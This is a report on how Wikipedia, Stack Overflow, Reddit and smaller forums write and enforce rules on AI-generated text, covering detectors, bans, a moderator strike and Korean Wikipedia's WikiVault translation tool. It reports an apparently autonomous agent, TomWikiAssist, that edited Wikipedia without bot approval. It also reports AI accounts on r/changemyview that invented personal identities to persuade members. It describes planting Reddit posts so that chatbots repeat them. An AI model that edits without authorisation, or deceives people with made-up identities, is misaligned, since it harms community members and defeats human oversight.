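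A contributor can avoid G15 by deleting the chatbot's greeting and testing the links, even if the article is full of false claims. In June 2026, Wikipedia's information page on large language models described G15's conditions as technical and seldom applicable, and advised editors not to rely heavily on speedy deletion.

By the end of 2025, editors had also agreed on a first version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models. It only prohibited using a model to generate a new article from scratch. Someone could still paste generated paragraphs into an existing article without breaking the guideline. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors regarded it as a placeholder.

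Two things then pushed them towards a broader rule. Reports to administrators increasingly concerned language models, and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quoted a complaint that editors "were being overwhelmed". In early March 2026, TomWikiAssist, an account that appeared to be an autonomous agent, created several articles and edited others. InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) reported that Wikipedia blocked the account for editing without permission, and that it then published posts alleging discrimination against AI.

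Wikipedia already required approval for bots, so the block didn't depend on a new AI rule. Editors worried about the possible scale of the damage. Ellia Lebleu, the founder of AI Cleanup, told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and do far more damage than even a person with a chatbot could.

Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, proposed the broader guideline, and editors adopted it on 20 March 2026 by 44 to 2 (Quartz reported 40 to 2). Its short text probably helped it pass, since earlier drafts contained more for editors to disagree about. Three years of cleaning up AI-written text had presumably changed some editors' minds as well.

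Editors gave two reasons for supporting a ban. The guideline's reason is that generated text often violates the content policies. Others value human authorship for its own sake. Barkeep49, an influential editor who wrote an early essay on Wikipedia's challenges with AI, told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians that people write the content. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) reports Lebleu's similar concern with preserving a human-written core. If models learned to cite accurately, most of the first reason would no longer apply but the second still would, so editors who now agree on a ban may later disagree.

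### What editors may still do with a model

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models bans editors from using them to generate or rewrite article text, except to polish their own text or to translate.

The guideline as adopted let editors ask a model to "suggest refinements to their own writing" and use some of the suggestions after checking them, as long as the model added no content of its own. The version in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) a week later allowed only "basic copyedits". The change closed a fairly large loophole, because "refinements" could describe a complete rewrite.

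Wikipedia's information page on large language models gives a strict reading of the new wording. An editor may accept a chatbot's corrections to spelling, punctuation, capitals and simple formatting, and occasional minor style changes, such as cutting a redundant phrase or splitting an overlong sentence. Anything that needs real rephrasing counts as rewriting, so an editor may ask a chatbot to find the typos in a paragraph but not to make it flow better. This reading doesn't have the force of the guideline, since an information page only explains Wikipedia's practices and may reflect less agreement.

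The copyediting exception is much harder to check in a new article than in an existing one. If a contributor writes a draft offline and has a model copyedit it before publishing, Wikipedia has no earlier version to compare it with, so the reviewer has to rely on the contributor's account of how much the model changed.

The second exception lets editors use LLMs to translate articles from other language editions if they know the source language well enough to check the result. Under Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation, translators may keep the raw output in a personal workspace or a draft while they work on it, but they must immediately tag it as needing review by someone skilled in both languages. This gives translators more freedom than other contributors, who are asked on the information page not to put raw model output into drafts at all.

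Editors may also use a model to find repetition in an article, suggest an outline or criticise a paragraph, as long as they judge each suggestion and write the text themselves. In discussions, editors shouldn't post generated arguments, and others may hide comments that are obviously generated. Someone with limited English may use a model to check grammar or translate a few words. According to the information page, editors should also use the edit summary, the short note attached to each change, to mention any model they used.

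### Why style is not enough for a sanction

The guideline requires more than "stylistic or linguistic signs" to justify a sanction, because some people naturally write like a chatbot. It directs editors to consider whether the text complies with the content policies and what else the contributor has done recently.

Tagging a page as AI-written risks accusing an editor falsely, but Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* describes this risk loosely. It warns that an expert who tags ten pages has probably accused one editor falsely, since experts are right about 90% of the time. That figure, from an experiment by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, is the share of AI texts that experts caught. The share of tags that are wrong also depends on how common AI text is. At the experiment's error rates, one tag in ten would be wrong if about a quarter of the pages examined were AI-generated.

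Removing text is easier to justify than punishing its author. According to the information page, editors who are certain or nearly certain that a model wrote a passage don't have to identify specific errors before acting. Whoever added the passage, or wants to restore it, has to show that it complies. According to a footnote, editors very often can't be that certain about a text's origin, but clear cases are still numerous, for example when someone who has created many articles admits to using AI.

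This presumption saves editors a lot of work, but it also gives them a reason to be overconfident, because they can skip the check that might prove them wrong if they are nearly certain. When a contributor denies using AI, a failed source check is much better grounds for removal, because anyone can repeat the check.

### One suspect article, from tag to block

Suppose a new account publishes an article about a small textile museum, with twelve references. Wikipedia's checks start before anyone has read it. Since 24 September 2026, the visual editor has warned people who paste text containing metadata from one of the major chatbots. Automatic filters log edits that look AI-generated, and since September 2026 they have also logged edits whose citations seem to come from a chatbot.

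A patroller who finds the article suspicious first identifies the edit that added the text. This is easy for a new page, but the AI Cleanup guide stresses this step for older ones because suspicious phrases surprisingly often date from before 2023, when hardly anyone used a chatbot to write for Wikipedia. The first version may also contain stronger evidence that later editors removed, since people often fix invented claims without realising that they came from a chatbot.

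Next the patroller adds the "AI-generated" tag, which shows readers a notice and puts the article in a category that other volunteers work through. According to the guide, the patroller should include a link to the suspicious edit. The tag doesn't remove any text, and it can stay on the article until someone has time to check the sources.

The reviewer might find that two of the twelve references don't exist, and remove them along with the sentences they supported. Three others are promotional websites, so the reviewer has to find better sources for those claims or cut them. The remaining seven are real and reliable, but the reviewer still has to read each one to check that the article summarises it accurately, which is the slowest part.

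The next step depends mostly on whether the museum is notable enough for an article. If it is, the reviewer can rewrite the text or cut it down to a stub, a few sentences that the sources clearly support. If the article is less than 90 days old and somebody can reasonably be expected to fix it, the reviewer can instead move it out of the encyclopedia into draft space. If the museum isn't notable, the reviewer can propose deletion or open a discussion. The two nonexistent references might also qualify the page for speedy deletion, once the reviewer has checked that they aren't the result of typing errors or web pages that have moved.

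Meanwhile, someone should contact the contributor. Wikipedia has standard warnings about AI use at four levels of severity, and two separate warnings for people who create new articles. A first warning gives a newcomer the chance to explain or stop. If the contributor continues, editors can take the case to a noticeboard, and an administrator may block the account for disruptive editing. Blocked editors can appeal, but administrators are likely to reject chatbot-written appeals without much discussion.

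### When one person has written hundreds

That procedure works tolerably for one museum article. If the same contributor has published 80 articles and each takes an hour to check, the clean-up needs 80 hours of volunteer time. By June 2026 English Wikipedia had adopted a guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, which lets editors undo a series of someone's contributions without reviewing them one by one.

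Editors can use the shortcut only if the contributor has been blocked for AI use, has become inactive (no more than five edits to articles in the past 30 days), has admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up, or has been the subject of a noticeboard discussion that approved the removal. A blocked contributor must also have had time to appeal, usually about a week, and must not have an appeal under way. In every case, the edits must match the timing and pattern of others that editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated. This protects work the contributor did before using a chatbot, which almost certainly includes anything from before 30 November 2022.

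For an article with no other significant author, an editor adds a special deletion notice. If nobody removes it within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the conditions are met and deletes the page. Anyone may object, even after the deletion, but must take responsibility for the text by checking all of it against its sources and correcting any errors.

The hour of checking estimated earlier now falls to whoever wants to keep an article, and nobody spends it on an article that no one wants. The drawback is that some accurate work disappears because no volunteer interested in the subject happened to look during those five days. That seems fair when a contributor has repeatedly invented sources. It is harder to defend when a contributor has merely gone inactive. That person may never see the notice, and the outcome then depends on whether editors identified the original pattern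 correctly.

### What Wiki Education measured

The best measurements of AI use and its consequences on Wikipedia come from Wiki Education, an American nonprofit that helps university students edit the encyclopedia as coursework. It knows who its contributors are, can email them, and has years of their older work for comparison. In the autumn term of 2025, its 6,410 students created 363 new articles and added about five million words, according to Wiki Education's *Reflecting on the Fall 2025 term for the Wikipedia Student Program*.

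Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, an account of what the organisation learned in 2025, reports that Pangram flagged 178 (5.8%) of 3,078 new articles by its participants. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, meaning that their cited sources did not support the text. Wiki Education's earlier spot checks could miss this problem because they had mainly confirmed that the sources existed. Articles that cite real sources for claims those sources don't support also tend to fall outside G15, which covers missing or absurd sources.

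Staff cleaned up the flagged articles and proposed deleting some of them. Other Wikipedia editors cancelled some of those proposals, so even careful reviewers disagreed about which articles should be deleted.

Wiki Education didn't publish a matching figure for articles that Pangram hadn't flagged, so the two-thirds figure has no baseline. Students also misread sources when they write without a chatbot. If 60% of unflagged articles also failed, a flag would be little help in predicting whether an article's citations support its claims. If 15% failed, a flagged article would be more than four times as likely to fail as an unflagged one. To measure the difference, reviewers would need a random sample of unflagged articles from the same courses, and would have to check the same number of claims in each article without knowing which ones Pangram had flagged.

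The same gap affects the testimony in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, said he always found some verifiability problem in text that Pangram had flagged. A determined reader could probably find one in many unflagged student articles too. It is still plausible that flagged text has more of these problems. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, said that current models can get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail when they have to match a particular claim to a particular source. One would expect this if a model wrote the sentence first and looked for a citation afterwards.

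At the start of the autumn 2025 term, Wiki Education began telling participants never to paste chatbot text into Wikipedia. It also added training and started emailing participants automatically when Pangram flagged their work. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that staff remove flagged text from live articles, then ask the participant to confirm each claim by quoting the source paragraph that supports it. Participants who can do this may put the text back.

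This is more lenient than the March guideline, under which generated text is unwelcome even if it is well sourced. It is also fairer to people the detector has wrongly flagged. Whitney Lew James, who teaches first-year writing at the University of Notre Dame, found that some flags came from AI text already in the articles her students were editing. A student in that position has done nothing wrong, and a conversation will usually make that clear.

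The share of student text that Pangram flagged was close to zero before ChatGPT, rose steadily afterwards and peaked in the spring 2025 term. After the interventions it fell to just above 10%. This figure covers all the text that students added, so it isn't comparable with the 5.8% above, which counts whole new articles. Most of the flags came from practice exercises and drafts that readers never see.

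The timing suggests that the interventions worked, since a rise that had lasted more than two years reversed in the term they began. But Wiki Education applied them to all its courses, so there is no untreated group for comparison. Some students may also have learned to disguise AI text, and Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to measure what Pangram misses. The interventions probably reduced AI use, though by less than the fall in flags if some students switched to tools that evade detection.

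Of the professors who received alerts and answered an end-of-term survey, 87% rated the messages as somewhat or very useful. Wiki Education is adding an exercise in which participants take a passage that Pangram flagged in earlier student work and try to verify it in the cited source.

### What other Wikipedias chose

German Wikipedia banned AI-generated articles a month before the English edition did. Almost two-thirds of participants supported the proposal in February 2026, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, so opposition was much stronger than in the English vote. German editors may still use AI to translate, find errors and do research. Ukrainian Wikipedia followed in May with a guideline similar to the English one. According to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026), its editors may use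 AI to proofread their own text, and to translate if they know both languages and check the result carefully.

Spanish Wikipedia may have gone further. RightThisMinute's *Wikipedia Bans Ai Generated Content With 2 Exceptions* describes a ban there with no exceptions, even for translation. The claim needs confirmation from Spanish Wikipedia's own policy pages, because it comes secondhand from a general-interest site and would make the Spanish rule much stricter than the others.

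Korean Wikipedia decided to build its own AI tool. The site has roughly a tenth as many articles as English Wikipedia but only about 2.5% as many active contributors, according to one of its editors, and it relies heavily on translation to fill the gaps. A longstanding contributor developed the tool, WikiVault, with money and support from Wikimedia Korea, the local association, and released it in spring 2025. WikiVault uses a language model to translate English articles and keeps their links, citations and templates working, which ordinary translation software often breaks. It can also search for sources and write a short draft on a topic an editor describes.

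*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) is based on an analysis of the site's public logs up to February 2026 and on interviews with ten of the tool's 55 users. The table shows how much all 55 users produced with the tool.

| Korean Wikipedia, launch to February 2026 | Total | With WikiVault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active editors | 49,080 | 55 | 0.11% |
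| Edits | 1,513,717 | 9,566 | 0.63% |
| New pages | 68,642 | 7,607 | 11.1% |
| Text added (million bytes) | 814 | 220 | 27.0% |

The average WikiVault edit added about 23,000 bytes, compared with about 400 for other edits. A small group of people using the tool supplied 27% of the new material, measured in bytes. Bytes include markup as well as prose, so that figure may overstate the tool's share of what people read.

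The developers had expected something like this and deliberately made the tool slightly inconvenient. Editors had to switch it on in their preferences, so that newcomers wouldn't produce many articles for others to clean up. A notice told users they had to review the translation. Every WikiVault edit carried a tag in the article's history, so people could find these edits without a detector. The team also released the tool before announcing it widely, because one participant feared that editors who hadn't tried it would get stuck in an exhausting argument about AI in general.

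Despite these precautions, articles arrived faster than volunteers could review them, and the community organised extra reviewing and eventually limited the tool's use. Song and colleagues also found that translations carried over English Wikipedia's choices about what to cover and how, which some Korean editors then corrected. They compared the length, readership and later editing of 4,360 WikiVault articles with those of similar articles created in the same week. These comparisons don't show how often claims match their sources, so the Korean results can't settle whether reviewed machine translation is as reliable as translation by hand.

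The Korean and English rules are more similar than they look. Editors used WikiVault mainly for translation, which the English guideline also permits, and only the drafting feature would clearly break the English rule. The bigger difference is that Korean editors can see exactly which edits involved the tool and adjust its limits accordingly, while English editors have to infer AI use afterward.

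The Wikimedia Foundation's own experiment ended much sooner. In June 2025 it began testing AI-generated summaries of Wikipedia articles for readers. Editors objected at once, one calling it a "ghastly idea", and the Foundation halted the test that month, though it remained interested in other uses of AI. Unlike WikiVault, which came from inside the Korean community and left its users responsible for each article, the summaries came from the Foundation and would have shown readers text that volunteers hadn't written. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder and a trustee of the Foundation, made a similar distinction in June 2026. InternetUA reported that he wouldn't let AI edit articles directly, but thought agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

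### Whether a ban keeps useful people away

One argument against a ban is that some people would struggle to contribute without a language model. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used language models to edit. One newcomer, whose first language wasn't English, proofread with ChatGPT. Another had to pay for transport to reach a library and used AI to learn about a topic before setting out. Several experienced editors agreed that models make it easier for newcomers to start.

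Experienced editors also benefited. They took on subjects they would otherwise have avoided, and one said others now had to correct fewer of his edits. Another received warm praise for a copyedit and then revealed that ChatGPT had done it. If those accounts are accurate, a strict ban deprives Wikipedia of some good work by people who know how to check it.

The newcomers had a harder time once they published. Someone who creates a first article with a chatbot has to judge straight away whether the sources are good enough, the tone is neutral and the content belongs in an encyclopedia. People used to learn this gradually, by fixing small errors and seeing how others responded. One newcomer told the researchers they had read the model's output several times but didn't know what to remove until another editor pointed out the problems. Zhou and colleagues call this a paradox of participation,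 because models make it easier to start contributing but harder to contribute well.

Supporters of the ban can cite the same interviews. Other editors were already rejecting newcomers' AI-assisted articles before the guideline existed, so a clear rule at least warns people before they waste time on one. The newcomer who proofread with ChatGPT could still use it to correct spelling and grammar, and the one who prepared for library visits could continue as before. Under the ban, newcomers lose the option of generating a finished article from a single prompt, and the interviews contain little evidence that they were doing that well.

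The interviews can't show how many people a ban would deter. All 16 participants had chosen to use a model and to talk about it, nine had been editing for more than five years, and the researchers didn't assess the quality of their edits. The interviews also took place before English Wikipedia adopted its ban, so participants couldn't describe its effects.

Another objection is that the guideline rewards lying about AI use. The Slop News reported this argument from an editor called GreenLipstickLesbian, one of the guideline's few opponents. A contributor who admits in the edit summary that a model rewrote a paragraph risks having it removed, while one who says nothing may go unnoticed. Supporters answered that disclosure doesn't help much if the text is still unchecked. An editor called NicheSports argued that hardly anyone reviews generated text well enough, although most people who use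 it believe they do.

Both points are probably right. Under a disclosure rule, reviewers would know where to look but would have just as much to check, as Korean editors found. The ban gives them grounds to refuse that work, but they know less about where AI text is. Some editors would accept even greater drawbacks. David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that the guideline isn't strict enough.

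The number of newcomers Wikipedia loses may depend on what happens after their first mistake. A student in Wiki Education's programme gets an email, a request to quote the source, and a chance to put the text back, while someone who arrives alone is more likely to get a standard warning and a deletion notice. One editor Zhou and colleagues interviewed published a draft and was told almost immediately that it looked machine-written and that Wikipedia didn't want that kind of material. He said he was glad people were being careful.

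## Setting and enforcing a rule on Stack Overflow, Reddit and other forums

Wikipedia's editors took more than three years to agree on a general rule about AI text. Stack Overflow had a rule five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but its moderators and the company that runs it spent much of the next summer fighting over how to enforce it.

### A ban made over a weekend

ChatGPT came out on Wednesday 30 November 2022. By the following Monday, the Stack Overflow moderators available that weekend had consulted the company and banned ChatGPT answers. They called the ban temporary because they didn't think a few volunteers had the right to impose a permanent rule on everyone. According to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), the current version of the rule, people were posting thousands of ChatGPT answers without the knowledge or willingness to check them. The answers were often wrong but looked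 plausible, so a specialist might have to read them carefully to find the mistake.

Volunteers couldn't examine each of that many answers, so the moderators decided to act against the people posting them. They could sanction anyone they believed was using ChatGPT, even if the answers were otherwise acceptable. ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* noted that the moderators hadn't specified the sanction, but in practice they could immediately suspend a user for 30 days. This made the ban quick to enforce, but a contributor could be suspended for a month by mistake.

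The moderators were right about the quality of the answers. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 questions from the site to ChatGPT and checked the replies by hand. They found that 52% of the replies contained incorrect information and 77% were too wordy. They also showed 12 participants ChatGPT's answers alongside human ones. The participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, largely because it was thorough and well written, and overlooked the misinformation in its answers 39% of the time.

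If both rates held across the site, about one ChatGPT answer in five would have been wrong without the reader noticing. Twelve people are too few to make that estimate very reliable, and the study tested a 2023 model. Models have become far better at programming since, so the 52% is a poor guide to answers pasted in today. The 39% may be less out of date, because readers don't get better at spotting fluent mistakes as mistakes become rarer, and they may well get worse if they stop looking.

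### The company's instruction to stop

On 29 May 2023 Stack Exchange privately told moderators across its network to stop using AI detectors and to stop suspending people for AI-generated content. It would accept only an admission by the author as evidence, and moderators were not to ask for one. Text that had obviously come straight from a chatbot, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission. If someone posted answers suspiciously fast, moderators could review the quality of the answers for that reason, but could not suspend the person for it. Stack Exchange (2023) published the full instruction only in late July.

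The company had tested detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, and the detectors wrongly flagged 32% of the posts (±6 percentage points) as AI-written. When it counted only posts that more than one detector flagged, the error rate was about 12%. Detectors have improved a lot since, but those error rates gave the company good reason to distrust them at the time.

The company did misinterpret one of its own figures, though. If two detectors each flag 32% of human posts, and both flag the same 12%, then at least one of them flags 32 + 32 − 12 = 52% of human posts. The company gave this as around 50%, then said that half of the posts flagged by either detector could be human. That doesn't follow, because the share of flagged posts that are human also depends on how common AI text is.

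Suppose moderators ran two detectors only on posts that already looked suspicious, half of which were AI-generated, and that both detectors flagged 80% of the AI posts. Out of 100 posts, they would get 40 correct flags and 6 wrong ones, so 87% of the flags would be right. That is much better than the company's explanation implied, but about one suspension in eight would still fall on an innocent user, which is hard to defend when each suspension lasts a month.

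The company was also worried about bias. Users in Pakistan were getting 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their share of participation would predict, compared with 2.7 times in Bangladesh and 0.6 times in the United States. The company blamed detectors that mistake second-language English for AI text. One commenter replied that people in some countries might use ChatGPT more. The suspension rates fit both explanations. Deciding between them would have required checking how often the suspensions in each country were mistaken, and Makyen, one of the moderators' representatives, pointed out that only the company could match users to locations in bulk.

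Moderators could still suspend someone for posting many bad answers, as long as they based the suspension on quality rather than AI use. But judging quality was slow, and the ban had let them avoid it.

### The strike and the terms that ended it

Moderators began organising in a private chat on 1 June 2023 and announced a strike on 5 June. They said the instruction banned nearly all moderation of AI-generated content. As they stopped work, spam and unreviewed posts piled up, especially on Stack Overflow.

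In IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), Philippe Beaudette, Stack Overflow's vice president of community, said that the use of AI detectors had coincided with a sharp rise in suspensions of people who had posted little or nothing before. He described the strikers as a "small number of moderators (22%)". Mithical, one of the strikers, countered that the 127 moderators on strike at the time made up most, if not all, of the network's most active moderation teams. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a few volunteers often do most of the work on these sites.

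The dispute was about more than AI. In *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. People repeatedly brought up an incident in 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator, Monica, without warning and several others resigned in protest. A former moderator said the same AI problem probably wouldn't have led to a strike in 2015. Contributors also resented that the company had changed the rules without consulting them, and that the public version of the policy conflicted with the private one. The researchers contacted 195 people to get 14 interviews, so the sample probably leans towards those who cared most about the dispute.

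During the strike, contributors asked for a formal say in future policies. One moderator proposed that any mandatory network-wide policy should go to moderators for at least seven business days before it took effect.

Three negotiators from each side reached an agreement on 2 August, and the strike ended on 7 August. According to DevClass, the main term on AI again allowed moderators to remove a post that showed one strong indicator of AI use or a combination of weaker ones. Moderators no longer needed an admission of AI use and regained most of their discretion.

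The indicators are secret. In the discussion under Stack Exchange's (2023) announcement of the result, a participant in the talks said the company had been willing to publish them, but the moderators had asked it not to. Secrecy makes it harder to remove the telltale signs before posting. Wikipedia's editors publish their list, which anyone can use to disguise AI text. But secrecy also means that a Stack Overflow contributor whose answer is removed can't find out exactly which standard it failed, and outsiders can't test how often the indicators are wrong.

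### The ban today, and the company's own AI

The temporary ban is still in force. The version dated 29 July 2026 prohibits all use of generative AI in posts, even to reword an answer the contributor wrote. Only the text in a user's profile is exempt, so the ban is stricter than Wikipedia's guideline, which makes exceptions for copyediting and translation. The main stated reason for the ban is still that AI answers are too often incorrect. That was clearly true in 2022, but the argument weakens as models improve. Volunteers' limited time to check answers is a more durable reason.

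Other sites in the network set their own policies. On those that allow AI text, contributors have to treat it as somebody else's work and cite it.

Reminding people of the rule seems to improve compliance. Stack Exchange tested a banner on Stack Overflow telling people that AI-generated answers weren't allowed. Stack Exchange (2024) reported that users in the test group had fewer posts flagged as AI-generated, with no significant effect on how many answers people posted. The company then offered the banner to every site in its network. Flags only count the posts that others notice, however, so some of the drop could come from people hiding their AI use more carefully.

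Meanwhile, the company has built its own AI tool, AI Assist, which it began testing in June 2025 and added to the main site that December. According to Stack Overflow's *AI for Developers, by Developers* (2025), the tool first searches Stack Overflow and the rest of the network for relevant posts, then summarises the best of them and credits their authors. A model then checks the summary for gaps and adds its own knowledge where necessary. If the search finds nothing relevant, the model answers the question by itself. At launch, the company said more than 285,000 people had used the tool.

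AI Assist conflicts with the ban less than it seems to, because its users know that a model is writing and its replies appear in a chat instead of among the human answers, where a reader might assume that a person vouches for them. The fallback is harder to reconcile with the ban, since the model answers when no community answer exists to check it against. Members disliked the tool. Stack Overflow's (2025) announcement on its discussion site stood at −272 votes, though the regulars who vote there are not typical of AI Assist users.

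The company has also run a trial called Answer Assistant, in which AI-generated answers stayed hidden until volunteers with enough reputation on the site approved them, according to Techzine's *Stack Exchange to experiment with AI answers after all*. The trial covered only sites whose moderators had agreed to take part. This approach keeps unchecked answers from going public, but it gives the same volunteers more to check.

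In June 2026 Stack Overflow (2026) opened a separate site where autonomous agents post for one another. An agent that has solved a new problem drafts a post and is instructed to show it to its human owner before publishing. This review depends on the agent following its instructions and the owner reading the draft. Each agent belongs to a Stack Overflow account, so bad posts should reflect badly on a person. Agents earn reputation by testing other agents' solutions rather than by writing new ones, which is sensible when answers are easy to generate. This announcement was also unpopular with members, and its score was −48 votes when *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* (2026), a blog post, discussed it.

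### Thousands of separate rules on Reddit

Reddit mostly lets the volunteer moderators of each subreddit set the rules on AI text, so a contribution that is welcome in one may get its author banned from another.

Travis Lloyd and colleagues interviewed 15 of these moderators for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023). The moderators had no single definition of AI-generated content, and their worries depended on what their subreddit was for, including lower quality on r/food, strained relationships on r/politics and less accurate information on r/AskHistorians. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, where people write stories from short prompts, rejected all AI use and dismissed the argument that ChatGPT was just another writing tool, like a spellchecker. A blanket ban like this leaves less room to argue about individual cases than a rule against "excessive" use. The moderators still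 found enforcement difficult, because the signs they relied on took a lot of time to check and were often unreliable.

For *AI Rules?* (2024), Lloyd and a different group of colleagues collected the rules of more than 300,000 public subreddits. Few had a rule about AI, but the number that did more than doubled within a year. AI rules were more common in large subreddits and in those about art or celebrities, and less common in those offering social support. Many were mainly about images, so the count overstates how many subreddits had addressed AI text.

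About 55% of the AI rules were unqualified bans. About 11% classed AI content as low effort and 7% as unoriginal. Only 1.4% cited a wider policy, such as Reddit's own terms, which is consistent with subreddits deciding for themselves how to handle AI content. The researchers caution against reading a missing rule as approval, because moderators tend to write one only after an incident shows that members disagree.

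The bans continue to cause arguments. In *Reddit's r/opensource AI Ban Targets the Wrong Problem*, Smith (2026) criticised the subreddit's crackdown on AI-generated software projects in October 2026. Smith argued that sweeping restrictions could exclude legitimate developers, and preferred rules that hold people accountable for the quality of their code. Such rules would be fairer, but someone would have to read the code. Moderators may not have time, which is presumably why many of them banned AI projects.

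r/AskHistorians shows what enforcement is like in a subreddit with high standards. Its moderators already removed any answer that wasn't thorough, because Reddit's voting rewards whatever appears first and a good historical answer takes time to write. They treat AI text in much the same way, although their policy permits some uses and lets people appeal. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, writes as one of those moderators. The team used to spend its time judging whether people knew their history, and now it also has to judge whether a person wrote the answer.

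Gilbert admits that the team has mistakenly banned real people as bots, and that others have left after being wrongly accused of using AI. Members also accuse one another, and once accused a famous historian who had taken part for years. The moderators delete all such accusations. According to Gilbert, the people accused often have disabilities or are still learning English. These claims are one moderator's testimony and are not based on a count.

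### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The subreddit's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, but in April 2025 the moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted 1,783 AI-generated replies there over about four months.

Some of the accounts made up personal experiences. One posed as a male rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the argument could be tailored to them.

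The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* claims that AI-written replies earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Personalised replies earned them about 18% of the time, replies written without personal details 17%, and replies from a model trained on successful past comments 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies.

The human rate included quick replies, so the difference, though large, doesn't show that the model argued three to six times better than a person trying equally hard. The made-up identities also make the result hard to interpret. A poster may have conceded to someone claiming to be a rape survivor out of sympathy or respect for the experience, and a person who told the same lie might also have done well. The small gap between 18% and 17% suggests that the guesses about each poster added little.

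The draft also reported that members never said they suspected AI had written these comments. That matters more for moderation than the persuasion figures do, because people in this subreddit read replies closely and look for weaknesses in them.

The moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked it to block publication of the results. Many members were angry that researchers had experimented on them without consent. The researchers argued that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it and that the experiment couldn't have worked if people had known about it. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the researchers decided not to publish.

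### How Reddit looks for bots

In May 2025, shortly after this came out, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the company would use outside services to check that some users were human. Reddit introduced new verification requirements in March 2026, but according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), an account has to prove that a person is behind it only when Reddit already suspects otherwise.

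Limiting the check to suspicious accounts spares most users the intrusion, and many people value Reddit for its anonymity. But a bot that doesn't arouse suspicion never faces the check. Even checking every account would only establish that a person controls it, and that person could still paste in a chatbot's writing. The Zurich researchers, who reviewed each comment before posting it, could presumably have passed.

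Marketers have a growing incentive to get past these checks. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) notes that AI chatbots often cite Reddit. A recommendation planted there can therefore turn up in a chatbot's answer. Novaknown found upvotes on sale for two cents each and estimated that about 20 of them, or 40 cents' worth, could lift a post into the range that chatbots quote. A moderator who suspects such a post has to look into the account's history, and the time this takes is worth far more than 40 cents.

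Reddit's response relies largely on its own AI. In July 2026 its systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*). Users' exposure to spam fell by 20%, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026). Both figures come from Reddit and cover only spam, which people can also write by hand. They leave out AI-written comments by sincere members, which aren't spam and which subreddit moderators still have to deal with themselves.

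### Smaller forums

Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, has one of the shortest rules. Its guidelines tell people not to post "generated comments or AI-edited comments" because the site is for conversation between humans. The moderators had avoided writing this down for years. In 2025 the moderator dang explained that the site had never allowed generated comments, but that the area was still fuzzy and the community was handling it well. The moderators added the written rule in March 2026. A thread about it by usefulposter, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, drew 4,102 points and 1,582 comments.

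Hacker News also discourages users from accusing one another of being shills or bots. In an earlier exchange, a moderator admitted misreading one case and said that the two rules together left plenty of room for mistakes. Reporting every suspicion in public fills discussions with accusations, though moderators have less information if readers keep quiet.

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, allows AI text as long as readers can see which parts are AI-written. Its 2025 policy let members put AI text in a labelled section that readers could open or ignore. Since 2026, members have had to put anything a model wrote in a special block that names the model. They may use AI for research and light editing. The moderators set the limit for light editing somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row.

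Their reason has more to do with testimony than with errors. When someone writes "I was surprised by this", readers take it as a report of what that person experienced, but a model can insert such a phrase without anyone having been surprised. One moderator also doubted that people can judge whether they truly stand behind text that a model wrote for them. This doubt is supported by the experience of a member who dictated most of a long series of posts, had Claude tidy the transcripts, and defended the method in the discussion of the new rule. After rereading the results, the member found them "basically useless" and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand, but mostly blamed the dictation for lacking detail.

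Several readers complained that they missed the new blocks, which looked too much like ordinary text. Others asked whether a good phrase borrowed from a chatbot needed a block. LessWrong enforces the rule with automated detection and human review. According to a rule quoted by one of its critics, LessWrong now runs established members' posts through much the same automated checks as newcomers' posts.

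The Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, first asked authors to disclose their AI use. This failed because people who had only used AI for research added unnecessary notices, while others posted low-effort generated text and claimed to have edited it substantially. In July 2026 the forum replaced disclosure with automatic labels based on Pangram's score (EA Forum, 2026). A post gets either no label or one of three, ranging from "Partly AI-written" to "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text would get no label, and authors can dispute the result.

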